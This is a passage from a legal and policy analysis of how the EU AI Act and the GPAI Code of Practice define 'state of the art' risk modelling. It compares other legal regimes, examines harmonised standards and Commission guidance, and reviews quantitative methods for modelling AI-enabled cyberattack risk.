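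"State of the art" may not mean the same thing in the Act and the Code. The Act uses it to describe "standardised" protocols, and a protocol usually becomes standardised only after many people have accepted it, whereas the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond what providers accept. The Act's list of definitions doesn't include the phrase.

### How other laws use the phrase

EU law on medical devices uses a more cautious version. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to take into account the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines this as what experts currently and generally accept as good practice, which need not be the most technologically advanced solution. The manufacturer makes its case with clinical data and published literature, which it must keep up to date while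 the device is on the market. For most devices above the lowest risk class, an independent certification body then checks the case.

The AI Act borrows the words "generally acknowledged" from medical device law for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the words do not appear in Article 55 or in the Code. The Code's definition counts against a signatory that wants the medical device standard, which would let it wait until a method was generally accepted.

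Data protection law is closer to the Code. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to secure personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first ruled specifically on these duties in 2023, in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*. Hackers had broken into the computers of Bulgaria's tax agency, and a woman whose data had leaked sued for damages.

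The breach did not in itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate, according to the case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024). But the agency had to prove that its measures were appropriate, and the national court had to examine their substance. Chambers' *Liability for data breaches and the recognition of non-material damage* explains that the organisation has some discretion in choosing its measures, and that the court reviews how it used that discretion. SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* reports the more detailed view of the CJEU's Advocate General, who advises that court before it rules. He said a court must look at what the measures were, how the organisation applied them and what effect they had in practice, and could also take codes of conduct into account.

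If a court took the same approach to Article 55, a provider couldn't answer the AI Office's questions just by naming a reputable method. A provider that used an event tree, for example, would also have to explain how it chose the branches and the numbers. The ruling would also protect providers. If criminals used an AI model to shut down a hospital, that wouldn't prove that the provider's risk modelling had been poor, because an attack can still happen when a good risk model puts its chance at 26 percent. The ruling on the burden of proof may not carry over, since the Bulgarian case was about damages and not a fine.

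The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, also addressed timing in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), which cover a neighbouring article that uses the same phrase. The guidelines say that organisations have to reassess the state of the art continually as technology progresses.

The Code supports the same reading, although its definition gives no date. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they release a model, so the natural test is which methods existed then. A method published a month later can't make the original assessment deficient. But Measure 1.3 requires signatories to keep their Frameworks at least state of the art and to review them at least every 12 months after release. A provider that still ignores the new method when it updates its Model Report two years later is in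 a much weaker position.

### Three levels of technical standard

German law separates these ideas more clearly than EU law does. In the 1970s, the owner of a farm within a mile of a planned nuclear reactor at Kalkar sued to have the reactor's licence revoked. The Atomic Energy Act required every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", and a lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for reactors of this type. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law and distinguished three ways of tying legal duties to technical progress.

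| Standard in German law | What an authority or court has to establish | Closest match in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | What most practitioners think | Best practice, though only providers' views count |
| State of the art | What is technically advanced, even without general recognition or confirmation in practice | State of the art |
| Existing scientific knowledge and technology | What current science shows to be necessary | Partly the state of the art, because the Code's definition includes the forefront of research |

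The court acknowledged the trade-off. The majority view of practitioners is relatively easy to establish but lags behind the technology. The state of the art avoids this lag but makes the facts harder for authorities and courts to establish. The AI Office faces the same difficulty. It could find out what 10 or 15 providers do by reading their Model Reports, but it would need experts who can judge whether a new method is any good to identify the forefront of research.

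The Code's definition is also more demanding than its label suggests, because it includes research, which belongs to the highest of the German levels. Eder and colleagues limit the standard to methods that are "available", meaning technically feasible and not merely an aspiration. This addresses a provider's possible objection that it can't be obliged to use an untried idea from a conference paper. The limit seems right, because Measure 3.3 requires providers to "use" the method.

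### Is the standard too uncertain to punish?

Under EU law, people and companies must be able to foresee what conduct can lead to a penalty. A provider could argue that "state of the art" fails this test for risk modelling. The definition doesn't specify any method or who decides what qualifies, and the drafters called the field under-developed four months before they made risk modelling compulsory. If the Commission announced only afterwards which methods were good enough, the provider would have had no fair chance to comply.

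Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, makes a broader version of this argument. He thinks the legislators used the concept of systemic risk as a stand-in for not knowing what these models might do. In his view, the Act "institutionalises" that uncertainty and leaves private companies to decide much of what the concept covers, which undermines the Act's aim of legal certainty. The same reasoning applies with more force to risk modelling, where a company has to use an undefined method to assess an unclear risk. Less critical scholars also see the ambiguity. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on the Act, writes in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the Act's most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

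The usual defence of an open standard is that lawmakers have no better option when technology moves fast. In Kalkar, the Federal Constitutional Court held that rigid rules would set safety back, and that the law must tolerate some uncertainty where the alternative is impractical regulation or none at all. This is a persuasive defence of the wording, but Kalkar was about licensing, where an applicant who misjudges the standard may have to revise its plans. Under Article 55, a provider that makes the same mistake may have to pay a fine.

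Imprecise legal standards can still carry penalties. The GDPR allows fines of up to EUR 10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Article 32, although that article doesn't list the measures that count as state of the art. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the conviction of a supermarket manager for selling products that only pharmacists could sell, such as vitamin C. The legal definition of a medicine was unclear in borderline cases, but the court expected a professional to take legal advice about the risk. Courts would probably expect the same of AI developers with large legal departments.

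Providers would still have a better argument than the supermarket manager, because a lawyer advising them on risk modelling has no rulings or settled professional practice to consult. French courts had already ruled on products similar to the manager's, so a lawyer could have warned him. Security engineers, by contrast with providers, have decades of shared practice, and a company that stores passwords without encryption knows it is doing something wrong.

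The objection is therefore weak when a provider submits the four-sentence narrative about hospitals and can't explain how it chose its method, because that provider should have foreseen trouble under any reading of the Code. It is much stronger when a provider picked one serious method over another and documented why, since that provider could hardly have known that the AI Office would prefer the other one. The Office could weaken the objection by telling a provider what it finds inadequate and giving it time to respond before the Commission considers a fine. The provider could then no longer say that it didn't know what the Office expected.

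### When several methods compete

If one provider uses event trees, another uses structured expert panels and a third runs simulations, and each can cite respectable research, a court is unlikely to rule that only one of these methods is state of the art. "Forefront" can cover several methods, and recital (f) presupposes that different methods can achieve equal outcomes. Each provider would have to show that its method was among the serious candidates for the risk in question and that it used the method competently.

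Courts also tend to leave scientific disputes to the authority in charge. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The judges declined to choose between the scientific views and instead checked whether the EU institutions had examined the evidence carefully and given reasons of comparable scientific quality for departing from the committee's advice.

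German courts developed a similar rule for nuclear plants. IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a legal brief against one such plant, quotes a 2008 summary of a 1985 ruling on the planned plant at Wyhl. Under that ruling, judges may not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes, or the resulting risk estimate, with their own.

This deference would help the AI Office if it rejected a method after a careful review, perhaps with advice from the scientific panel. It would help much less if the Office simply preferred another method. In the nuclear cases, the law required the authority to decide whether the precautions were sufficient before the plant could operate, but under the Code, the signatory chooses the method and the Office reviews it.

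Cost could also matter. The Code's definition doesn't mention cost, unlike Article 32 of the GDPR, but Eder and colleagues would weigh a method's effectiveness against its burden. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's references to the state of the art with proportionality and with the safety-law principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". On either view, a provider could decline to run a simulation that costs ten times as much as an event tree and hardly improves the result.

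That argument is weaker when the possible harm is severe and poorly understood. Recital (g) commits signatories to the precautionary principle for such risks, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) reads that recital together with the Code's recital on proportionality. The Future Society, in its summary, likewise accepts more demanding measures, even at greater cost, where risks are uncertain or elevated.

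A court could also look for what the competing methods have in common. If event trees, expert panels and simulations, done properly, all require the analyst to state the main assumptions, then a risk model that does not state them is below the state of the art, whichever method its author claims to have used. The AI Office could make this argument without picking a method, but it would need evidence that experts who use each method regard explicit assumptions as part of good work. Whether that evidence exists depends on the research and on what providers do in practice.

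Competing methods can also give the Office a reason to ask for more analysis. For example, a provider might set a limit of EUR 30 million a year on the expected loss from hospital attacks. An event tree estimates the loss at EUR 15 million, but an equally respectable expert panel estimates it at EUR 60 million. The provider may be free to choose the event tree, but if it knows about the panel's estimate, it has to explain why it trusts the lower figure, because its safety margin must account for the uncertainty of the assessment.

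## How European standards and official guidance could define the methods

If an official document described good risk modelling, the AI Office would not have to prove case by case what experts expect. The EU has several instruments for this. A harmonised standard is the strongest but takes the longest to produce.

### How a harmonised standard gains legal force

Private standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. For AI, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations such as DIN in Germany. The process has six steps, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* and the European Commission's FAQ on standards:

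1. The Commission issues a standardisation request that specifies which legal requirements the standard should cover.
2. Experts from industry, academia and society draft the standard in a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC called JTC 21. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't take part in the drafting.
3. The national standards organisations collect comments on the draft in a public enquiry and vote on it.
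4. They normally hold a second, formal vote.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks it against the AI Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The citation gives the standard its legal effect. Under Article 40 of the Act, a provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform to the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. The Commission explains that authorities then have to disprove conformity.

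Article 55(2) applies this rule to models with systemic risk, and Article 53(4) applies it to the documentation and copyright duties of all general-purpose model providers. If a standard on systemic risk appeared, signatories could no longer rely on the Code. The standard would be voluntary but binding in practice, because a signatory that ignored it would have to justify its own means of compliance, as Meta would today.

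Suppose such a standard described event trees and required a source for every probability. A provider that followed it would be presumed to comply, and the AI Office would need evidence to show that the assessment was still inadequate. A provider could use an expert panel instead, but it would have to show that its method complies. The Office could not order it to use an event tree merely because the standard described one.

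The CJEU clarified the legal status of these documents in two cases. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued a supplier whose stone had swollen under a new youth centre in Dublin and damaged the building. The Irish Supreme Court asked the CJEU about the European standard for such stone. The CJEU held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, so the court can interpret it. If a provider and the AI Office disagreed about what such a standard on risk modelling meant by "assumption", the EU's judges would make the final decision.

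The court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish judges on how to establish whether the stone met the contract. This somewhat supports the view that a standard's own test isn't the only admissible evidence, although the case involved a contract between two companies, not a regulator.

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two nonprofits asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. The Commission refused because the standards bodies hold the copyright. The CJEU ruled for the nonprofits, holding that people must be able to read standards that form part of EU law. Outside researchers could therefore check a provider's risk modelling against a cited standard without buying it. The ruling doesn't help them at the drafting stage, when they could still change the text. For example, the German edition of JTC 21's draft on risk management costs at least EUR 173.40, according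 to the catalogue entry for DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

### No standard for systemic risk is under way

*Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk AI systems "without undue delay", but for general-purpose models only "as applicable". This wording gives the Commission considerable freedom over timing.

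So far the Commission has chosen to wait. Its first request, in May 2023, predates the final Act. The recitals of a later request, *Standardisation request AI Act*, concern high-risk AI systems. In the Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, the presumption of conformity covers the requirements for those systems in Articles 9 to 15, and not the duties in Article 55. The Commission's FAQ lists ten areas for standards, from data quality to cybersecurity, all of which concern AI systems.

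The delay is deliberate. *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code first and that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030. That date looks realistic given how long the Act's first harmonised standard took. The Commission announced the citation of that standard, which covers quality management for providers of high-risk systems, on 19 October 2026, 41 months after the first request (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). At the same pace, a request for standards on systemic risk made in January 2027 would lead to a citation in June 2030.

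The other route was for experts to start a project of their own. In September 2025, however, the standards bodies postponed all new AI proposals not directly linked to the Commission's existing request until JTC 21 had dealt with the comments on the standards it was already due to deliver, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

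In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the European standardisation system that would speed it up and give smaller companies more say (EUbusiness, *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC can already publish a JTC 21 standard without the second vote if the vote in the public enquiry is positive. The experts then deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If someone pointed out during the enquiry that a draft lacked a rule on assumptions, the experts would therefore not address the comment until the second edition.

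There is some tension between developing standards quickly and developing them openly. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). When the European Ombudsman opened the inquiry, it noted that the standards bodies have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the appropriate level of safety, as well as technical ones. A standard on systemic risk would involve many such choices, such as whether a trial with 20 people is enough to support a figure in a risk model.

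### The draft standard on risk management

The closest thing to a European standard on risk modelling is prEN 18228, JTC 21's draft for high-risk AI systems. The draft text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May. DIN collected comments on it until 11 November 2026, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, forecasts publication on 30 March 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* dates the adoption of the quality management standard to 12 July 2026, and the citation of that standard was announced about 14 weeks later. At the same pace after publication, the risk management standard could gain legal effect in July 2027.

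The draft sets out a process in which the provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them and then monitors whether the controls work. It doesn't impose a particular technique, though according to its introduction, other standards or regulations can require "specific methods for managing risk". Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft doesn't specify an acceptable level. It defines risk by probability and severity, with a note that severity need not be a number. On these points it resembles the Code.

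The document has a clause on identifying risk scenarios and about two pages on estimating risk. None of its 12 main clauses has a heading on assumptions, uncertainty or sensitivity analysis. One main clause does cover a "risk management file", defined as the set of records that risk management produces. The Code lets a provider wait until the AI Office asks before writing the explanation for its method, but a provider that kept such a file could hardly wait that long.

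The draft's definition of harm is a poor fit for systemic risk. It covers injury to people's health and interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property or critical infrastructure counts only if it can lead to one of these. A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital would count because patients could be hurt. An attack that stops a container port and causes EUR 50 million in losses might not, even though it could have a significant impact on the EU market, which is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk.

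The draft also starts from an AI system's "intended purpose" and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. This works for software that screens job applicants, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The misuse part is more useful, because the draft explicitly includes intentional misuse and treats cyber threats as hazards.

A provider could still borrow the process, for instance by keeping the chain from hazard to harm and adding economic damage to the harms it covers. But the provider would get no presumption of conformity with Article 55. Following the draft also would not show that the provider's methods met the Code's higher standard, because the draft, like medical device law, equates the state of the art with generally accepted good practice.

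### International standards list techniques

Recital (d) of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognises that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" as far as these cover the chapter's provisions. The obvious candidates for risk modelling are ISO 31000, IEC 31010 and ISO/IEC 23894.

ISO 31000 is a short set of guidelines on risk management for any organisation. It describes a process but no techniques. The 2019 edition of its companion, IEC 31010, describes around 40 techniques, including event trees, structured expert panels and simulations. It explains the uses, required inputs and weaknesses of each, but leaves the choice to the user. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO 31000 to AI. It adds typical sources of AI risk and shows how risk management fits the stages of an AI system's life, but it does not prescribe a modelling method either.

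A provider that tells the AI Office "we follow ISO 31000" has therefore said very little about its risk model. Even the four-sentence narrative about hospitals could have come from a process that loosely followed the standard. IEC 31010 is slightly more useful to a provider because it supports a claim that an event tree is a recognised technique. But a standards committee's recognition is closer to the German idea of generally recognised technical rules than to the forefront of research.

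The international standards may help the AI Office more than the providers. ISO 31000 advises analysts to consider the sensitivity of their results and their confidence in them. It also advises them to document their assumptions and the limits of their techniques, and to communicate these to decision-makers. This is only guidance, but if the Office asks a provider that relies on ISO 31000 for its assumptions, the provider can't easily refuse, because the standard it chose advises documenting them.

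ISO 31000 also takes the organisation's perspective, defining risk as the effect of uncertainty on the organisation's objectives. A company could follow it faithfully and concentrate on lawsuits and lost customers. JTC 21's draft on risk management expressly excludes risks to organisations and covers ISO 31000 only in an annex for information. The Commission raised a similar objection to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management systems. It found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act's and asked for a new European standard.

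### Binding rules without a standard

If standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. It adopts them by implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of member state representatives votes. A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a standard. A provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. Providers are therefore under more pressure to follow common specifications than standards, but they are still not obliged to use the method described.

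The Commission can't use this fallback for risk modelling yet. Article 41 requires it to request a harmonised standard first. It can then step in only if the standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and if no citation is expected within a reasonable time. These conditions can't be met because the Commission has decided to wait before requesting a standard on systemic risk.

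Article 56 also lets the AI Office encourage a review of the Code of Practice, in particular in light of emerging standards. A revised Measure 3.3 could name acceptable methods or, more modestly, list what a risk model has to contain. It would bind only those who agreed to sign the new version. The last round of drafting suggests that agreement would be hard to get, because the more detailed requirements on uncertainty and justification disappeared between March and July 2025.

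The 2024 text of Article 56 also allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" in the EU. The legislators amended the article in 2026, so the effect of approval now depends on the new wording. In any case, approval would add little on risk modelling. If the Commission extended the current Code to Meta, Meta would have to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods, but the approval would not clarify which methods qualify.

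The most forceful option in the 2024 text is for the Commission to replace a code that the AI Office judges inadequate with "common rules" for implementing the duties in Articles 53 and 55. These may cover the procedures for assessing systemic risks and the related documentation. Unlike a standard, they would apply directly to every provider subject to those duties. A rule that each risk model must state its assumptions and the evidence for them would fall well within this power. A rule that imposed event trees would be more open to challenge in court, because Article 55 leaves the choice of method open and the common rules would be an implementing act, which can spell out what a law requires but can't add to it.

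The political obstacle is at least as large. To use this power, the Commission would have to declare the Code inadequate, even though it endorsed the Code in 2025 and most large Western developers rely on it. It would probably lose those developers' cooperation for a while. This seems a large sacrifice for settling a question about one Measure.

### Guidelines

The Commission can issue guidelines much more quickly, because neither the member states nor the standards bodies have to vote on them. Guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU courts can interpret the Act with final authority. But they limit what the Commission can do. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, the CJEU held that the Commission can't depart from its own published guidelines in an individual case without giving good reasons. If the Commission stated in guidelines that a documented event tree was enough for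 modelling cyber offence risk, it would find it hard to fine a provider for using one.

Guidelines would have more weight for signatories than for other providers, since recital (i) of the Code calls for interpreting the chapter in line with AI Office guidance. The Office could use them to confirm that "any information relevant to understanding" the results includes all the main assumptions. This would close the gap over assumptions about hospitals' defences, for example. This reading would not create a new duty, so courts would uphold it only if they found it reasonable.

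Guidelines on risk modelling do not appear to be a priority. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed the recent amendments, listed 12 sets of guidance in preparation. Most concern high-risk systems, and none deals with how to model systemic risks.

### A checklist for Measure 3.3

The AI Office's work on other parts of the Code shows how it might proceed. Commitment 8 requires signatories to allocate responsibility for systemic risk within the company, and its wording is about as open as Measure 3.3's. On 28 October 2026, the Commission's department for digital policy published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), a study of how to interpret Commitment 8.

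The study first interprets the three Measures of Commitment 8 using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (the principle that a provision should be read so that it has a practical effect). It then compares the Measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries. Finally, it uses the results to set priorities for implementation and to produce a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

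There appears to be no comparable study of Measure 3.3, but the same steps would work. *Effet utile* is the best argument for explicit assumptions, because nobody can check a risk model without them, while proportionality would limit the detail for small risks. Applied to the hospital example, the checklist might look like this (the questions are invented, but each has a basis in the Code):

| Question for the provider | Basis in the Code | Answer in the hospital example |
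|---|---|---|
| Which steps lead from the scenario to the harm? | Measure 3.3 and the definition of risk modelling | Attempt, safeguards, working attack, target |
| Which known pathways does the model leave out, and why? | Measures 2.1 and 3.3 | A stolen copy without safeguards, which the provider has to add or explain |
| What is the evidence for each input? | Measure 7.3(1) | For the 0.1, a trial with 20 people; for the 200 attempts, perhaps only a guess |
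| Which result would reverse the decision to release? | Measure 7.2 | A chance above 0.2 of building a working attack |
| Why did the provider choose this method? | Measure 10.1 | The steps follow one another, so an event tree fits |

A provider could answer all five questions in prose, without an event tree. The fourth question is the most open to dispute, because a signatory can argue that Measure 7.2 concerns only outside events. A study could address that objection in a few pages, which would be more useful than a general call for rigour.

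Such a study would have no binding force. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has published outside studies on these models with a disclaimer that the contents don't necessarily reflect the Commission's position, for example in the study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. A checklist would still give providers notice of what the Office expected, which would weaken the defence that they could not have known.

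The Office can also use workshops to make open wording concrete. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented a scoring system for the qualifications and independence of the external evaluators who test AI models, and experts from 19 organisations commented on it. The Office released its report on the European Commission page *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, dated 21 October. The report gives the Office's "current views", which may change as the field develops, so it has even less legal force than guidelines but is much easier to correct.

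The next workshop, in January 2027, will discuss the state of the art in embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to submit proposals, which the Office will combine into one document for discussion. The Office could do the same for risk modelling, which would give it a record of what specialists in event trees, expert panels and simulations all consider necessary. A court might want to see that record.

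### Risk models built for the AI Office

The AI Office is also paying outside experts to build risk models. Its EUR 9.08 million tender for technical assistance has six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks. For each of these five lots, the tender text (European Commission, *Artificial Intelligence Act*) provides for several risk modelling workshops with the AI Office. The workshops are to produce a risk model, risk scenarios and thresholds, which then inform further work on evaluations.

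FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the consortium for the lot on CBRN threats. It will supply threat models, benchmarks for the risk scenarios and assessments of frontier models, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. According to SecureBio (2026), another member, the consortium also includes SaferAI and GovAI, which research AI risk management and governance.

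These contracts could influence what the Office asks more than any of the documents above. Suppose the workshops on cyber offence estimate the chance of building a working attack at 0.25, while the provider in the hospital example estimates it at 0.1. The Office could ask the provider to explain the difference. It could also send its findings to all signatories, who would have to take them into account under Measure 2.1. If the Office's risk model included a stolen copy of the AI model, a reviewer would notice at once that a provider's risk model did not.

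But a contractor's risk model has no legal force. The provider may have better data about its users than the workshop had, so its lower figure may be right. If the Commission relied on its figure of 0.25 against a provider, it would have to disclose enough of the reasoning for the provider to challenge it. The tender also provides for evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. Secrecy makes sense for tests, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. The case for keeping risk models secret is more mixed, because outsiders can only correct assumptions they can see, but nobody should publish a detailed pathway to a biological weapon.

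### The case against fixing a method now

The usual objection to an early standard is that the science isn't ready. A method that looks advanced when the standard is requested in 2027 may be out of date by the time the standard is cited in 2030. Signatories normally update their Model Reports every six months, so they would go through about seven rounds of reports while experts were still drafting the standard. Bertuzzi also notes that technological advances could make standards for these models less relevant.

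A weak standard could also leave the AI Office worse off than it is now. Suppose a provider assigns a probability of 0.05 to the step of building a working attack and doesn't explain why. The Office can question that number today. But if a harmonised standard described event trees without requiring evidence for the probabilities, the provider would benefit from the presumption of conformity. This is a realistic danger because companies have the most experts to send to standards committees.

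Waiting for a standard also causes problems. Without one, each provider builds its risk models in its own way, and the Office can't easily compare them. Providers that want to do enough work don't know how much that is, and careless ones can use the lack of a standard as an excuse. If this lasts until 2030, it will affect several generations of models.

The Office could avoid much of the disagreement by letting providers choose the technique and specifying only what they must show about a risk model, such as its assumptions, the evidence for each and the point at which the conclusion would change. These requirements would probably go out of date more slowly than any particular technique. They would also suit the Commission's approach, since it described such standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based" in its request for standards on high-risk AI.

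Even then, someone has to decide what counts as sufficient evidence. The answer will differ between cyber offence, where providers can observe attempts, and loss of control, where they have far less to observe. Guidelines or a workshop report could set a provisional threshold for each risk, and the Office could change it within months if it proved wrong.

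## Whether research and provider practice supply an agreed method

No official European document describes how to model systemic risks, so for now the AI Office has to learn how to do it well from researchers and providers. Common practice among providers can establish best practice under the Code, but research can advance the state of the art beyond best practice.

Researchers use the term "risk modelling" more broadly than the Code does. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines it as building scenarios and then estimating how likely and how severe the harm is. The Code treats these as two steps with separate rules. Researchers' argument that good risk modelling needs numbers therefore applies mainly to estimation, under Measure 3.4, which expressly allows estimates in words.

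### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

The most detailed published method comes from the research organisation SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps. The analyst chooses scenarios, breaks each into measurable factors, and estimates the risk without AI. The analyst then picks indicators of what an AI model can do, such as test scores, asks experts how each score would change the factors, and combines their answers. SaferAI intends the method for the four risks that the Code always covers, but not for slow and diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

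*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each risk model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. In the hospital example, the 200 attempts might come from 50 groups making four attempts each. A reviewer could then ask separately whether AI attracts new groups and whether it leads existing groups to make more attempts.

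SaferAI breaks the chance of success down further into the attacker's individual steps, which it took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds, assuming that the attacker has completed the previous step and that the AI model has reached a certain level on one of two hacking tests. For every factor, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of possible yearly losses.

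Collecting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. SaferAI asked each of them for about 50 estimates, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, it had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

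The best AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute the reductions partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI. The AI in the study is more than a year old, so the results probably understate what attackers can do now.

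The disagreement between the estimators is more useful to a regulator than the results. In the ransomware scenario, where both humans and simulated experts gave estimates, the two groups' probabilities differed by only 6 percent on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps multiply, so if two factors are each 70 percent lower, the total is 91 percent lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could therefore differ more than tenfold. In the hospital example, an error of that size would turn EUR 15 million a year into EUR 150 million, five times the provider's limit.

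The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. This is awkward for the AI Office because the Code's strict rules on evaluations don't cover those quantities.

Murray and colleagues analysed the sensitivity of their results in two ways. They first used Shapley values, which divide the increase in risk among the factors. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their chance of success, the risk grows eightfold. The number of attackers then accounts for one third of the increase and the chance of success for two thirds, because quadrupling is the same as doubling twice. Murray and colleagues also calculated how much the distribution of losses would change if an analyst knew one factor exactly. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on just one would leave much of the uncertainty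 in place.

The study doesn't set a limit for acceptable risk, so neither calculation shows whether a decision to release a model would change. A provider that has set a limit could work this out with much simpler arithmetic, as in the hospital example.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. They also assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous capabilities, so their risk models leave out the provider's safeguards. A provider that used one of these risk models would have to add its safeguards and supply its own evidence for that step.

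### Risk bands and Bayesian networks

A provider that distrusts exact figures could use broad bands instead. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes this, building on methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. The analyst examines an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and what it has access to, and traces pathways forward from these to possible harms and backward from the harms. According to a summary by Murray and colleagues, the analyst then multiplies three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse leads to harm. The analyst places the result in a wide likelihood band, and a matrix combines this band with the severity of the harm to give one of ten risk levels.

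The method requires analysts to document their assumptions and uncertainty. Murray and colleagues' main criticism is that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Bands avoid false precision, but they can also hide differences that would change a reviewer's conclusion. In the hospital example, the conclusion depends on whether the chance of building a working attack is 0.1 or 0.4, and a band that spans a factor of ten could easily contain both.

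*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2026) favours Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects, and each effect has a table with its probability for every combination of its causes. The analyst can include defences as well as attacks, and can update the whole network when new evidence arrives.

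For example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new AI model would greatly help people write phishing emails. The model then passes a test that 80 percent of such helpful models pass, but only 20 percent of others. The probability rises to about 63 percent:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

A reviewer can see both the starting assumption and how much weight the test was given as evidence. If the provider had started from 10 percent, the same test would have raised the probability to only about 31 percent.

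But the tables quickly become unmanageable as causes are added. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for eight combinations, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't represent loops, such as defenders responding to an attack and attackers then changing their tactics. The Berkeley paper applies the approach to a case study on phishing but doesn't propose a definitive threshold for unacceptable risk.

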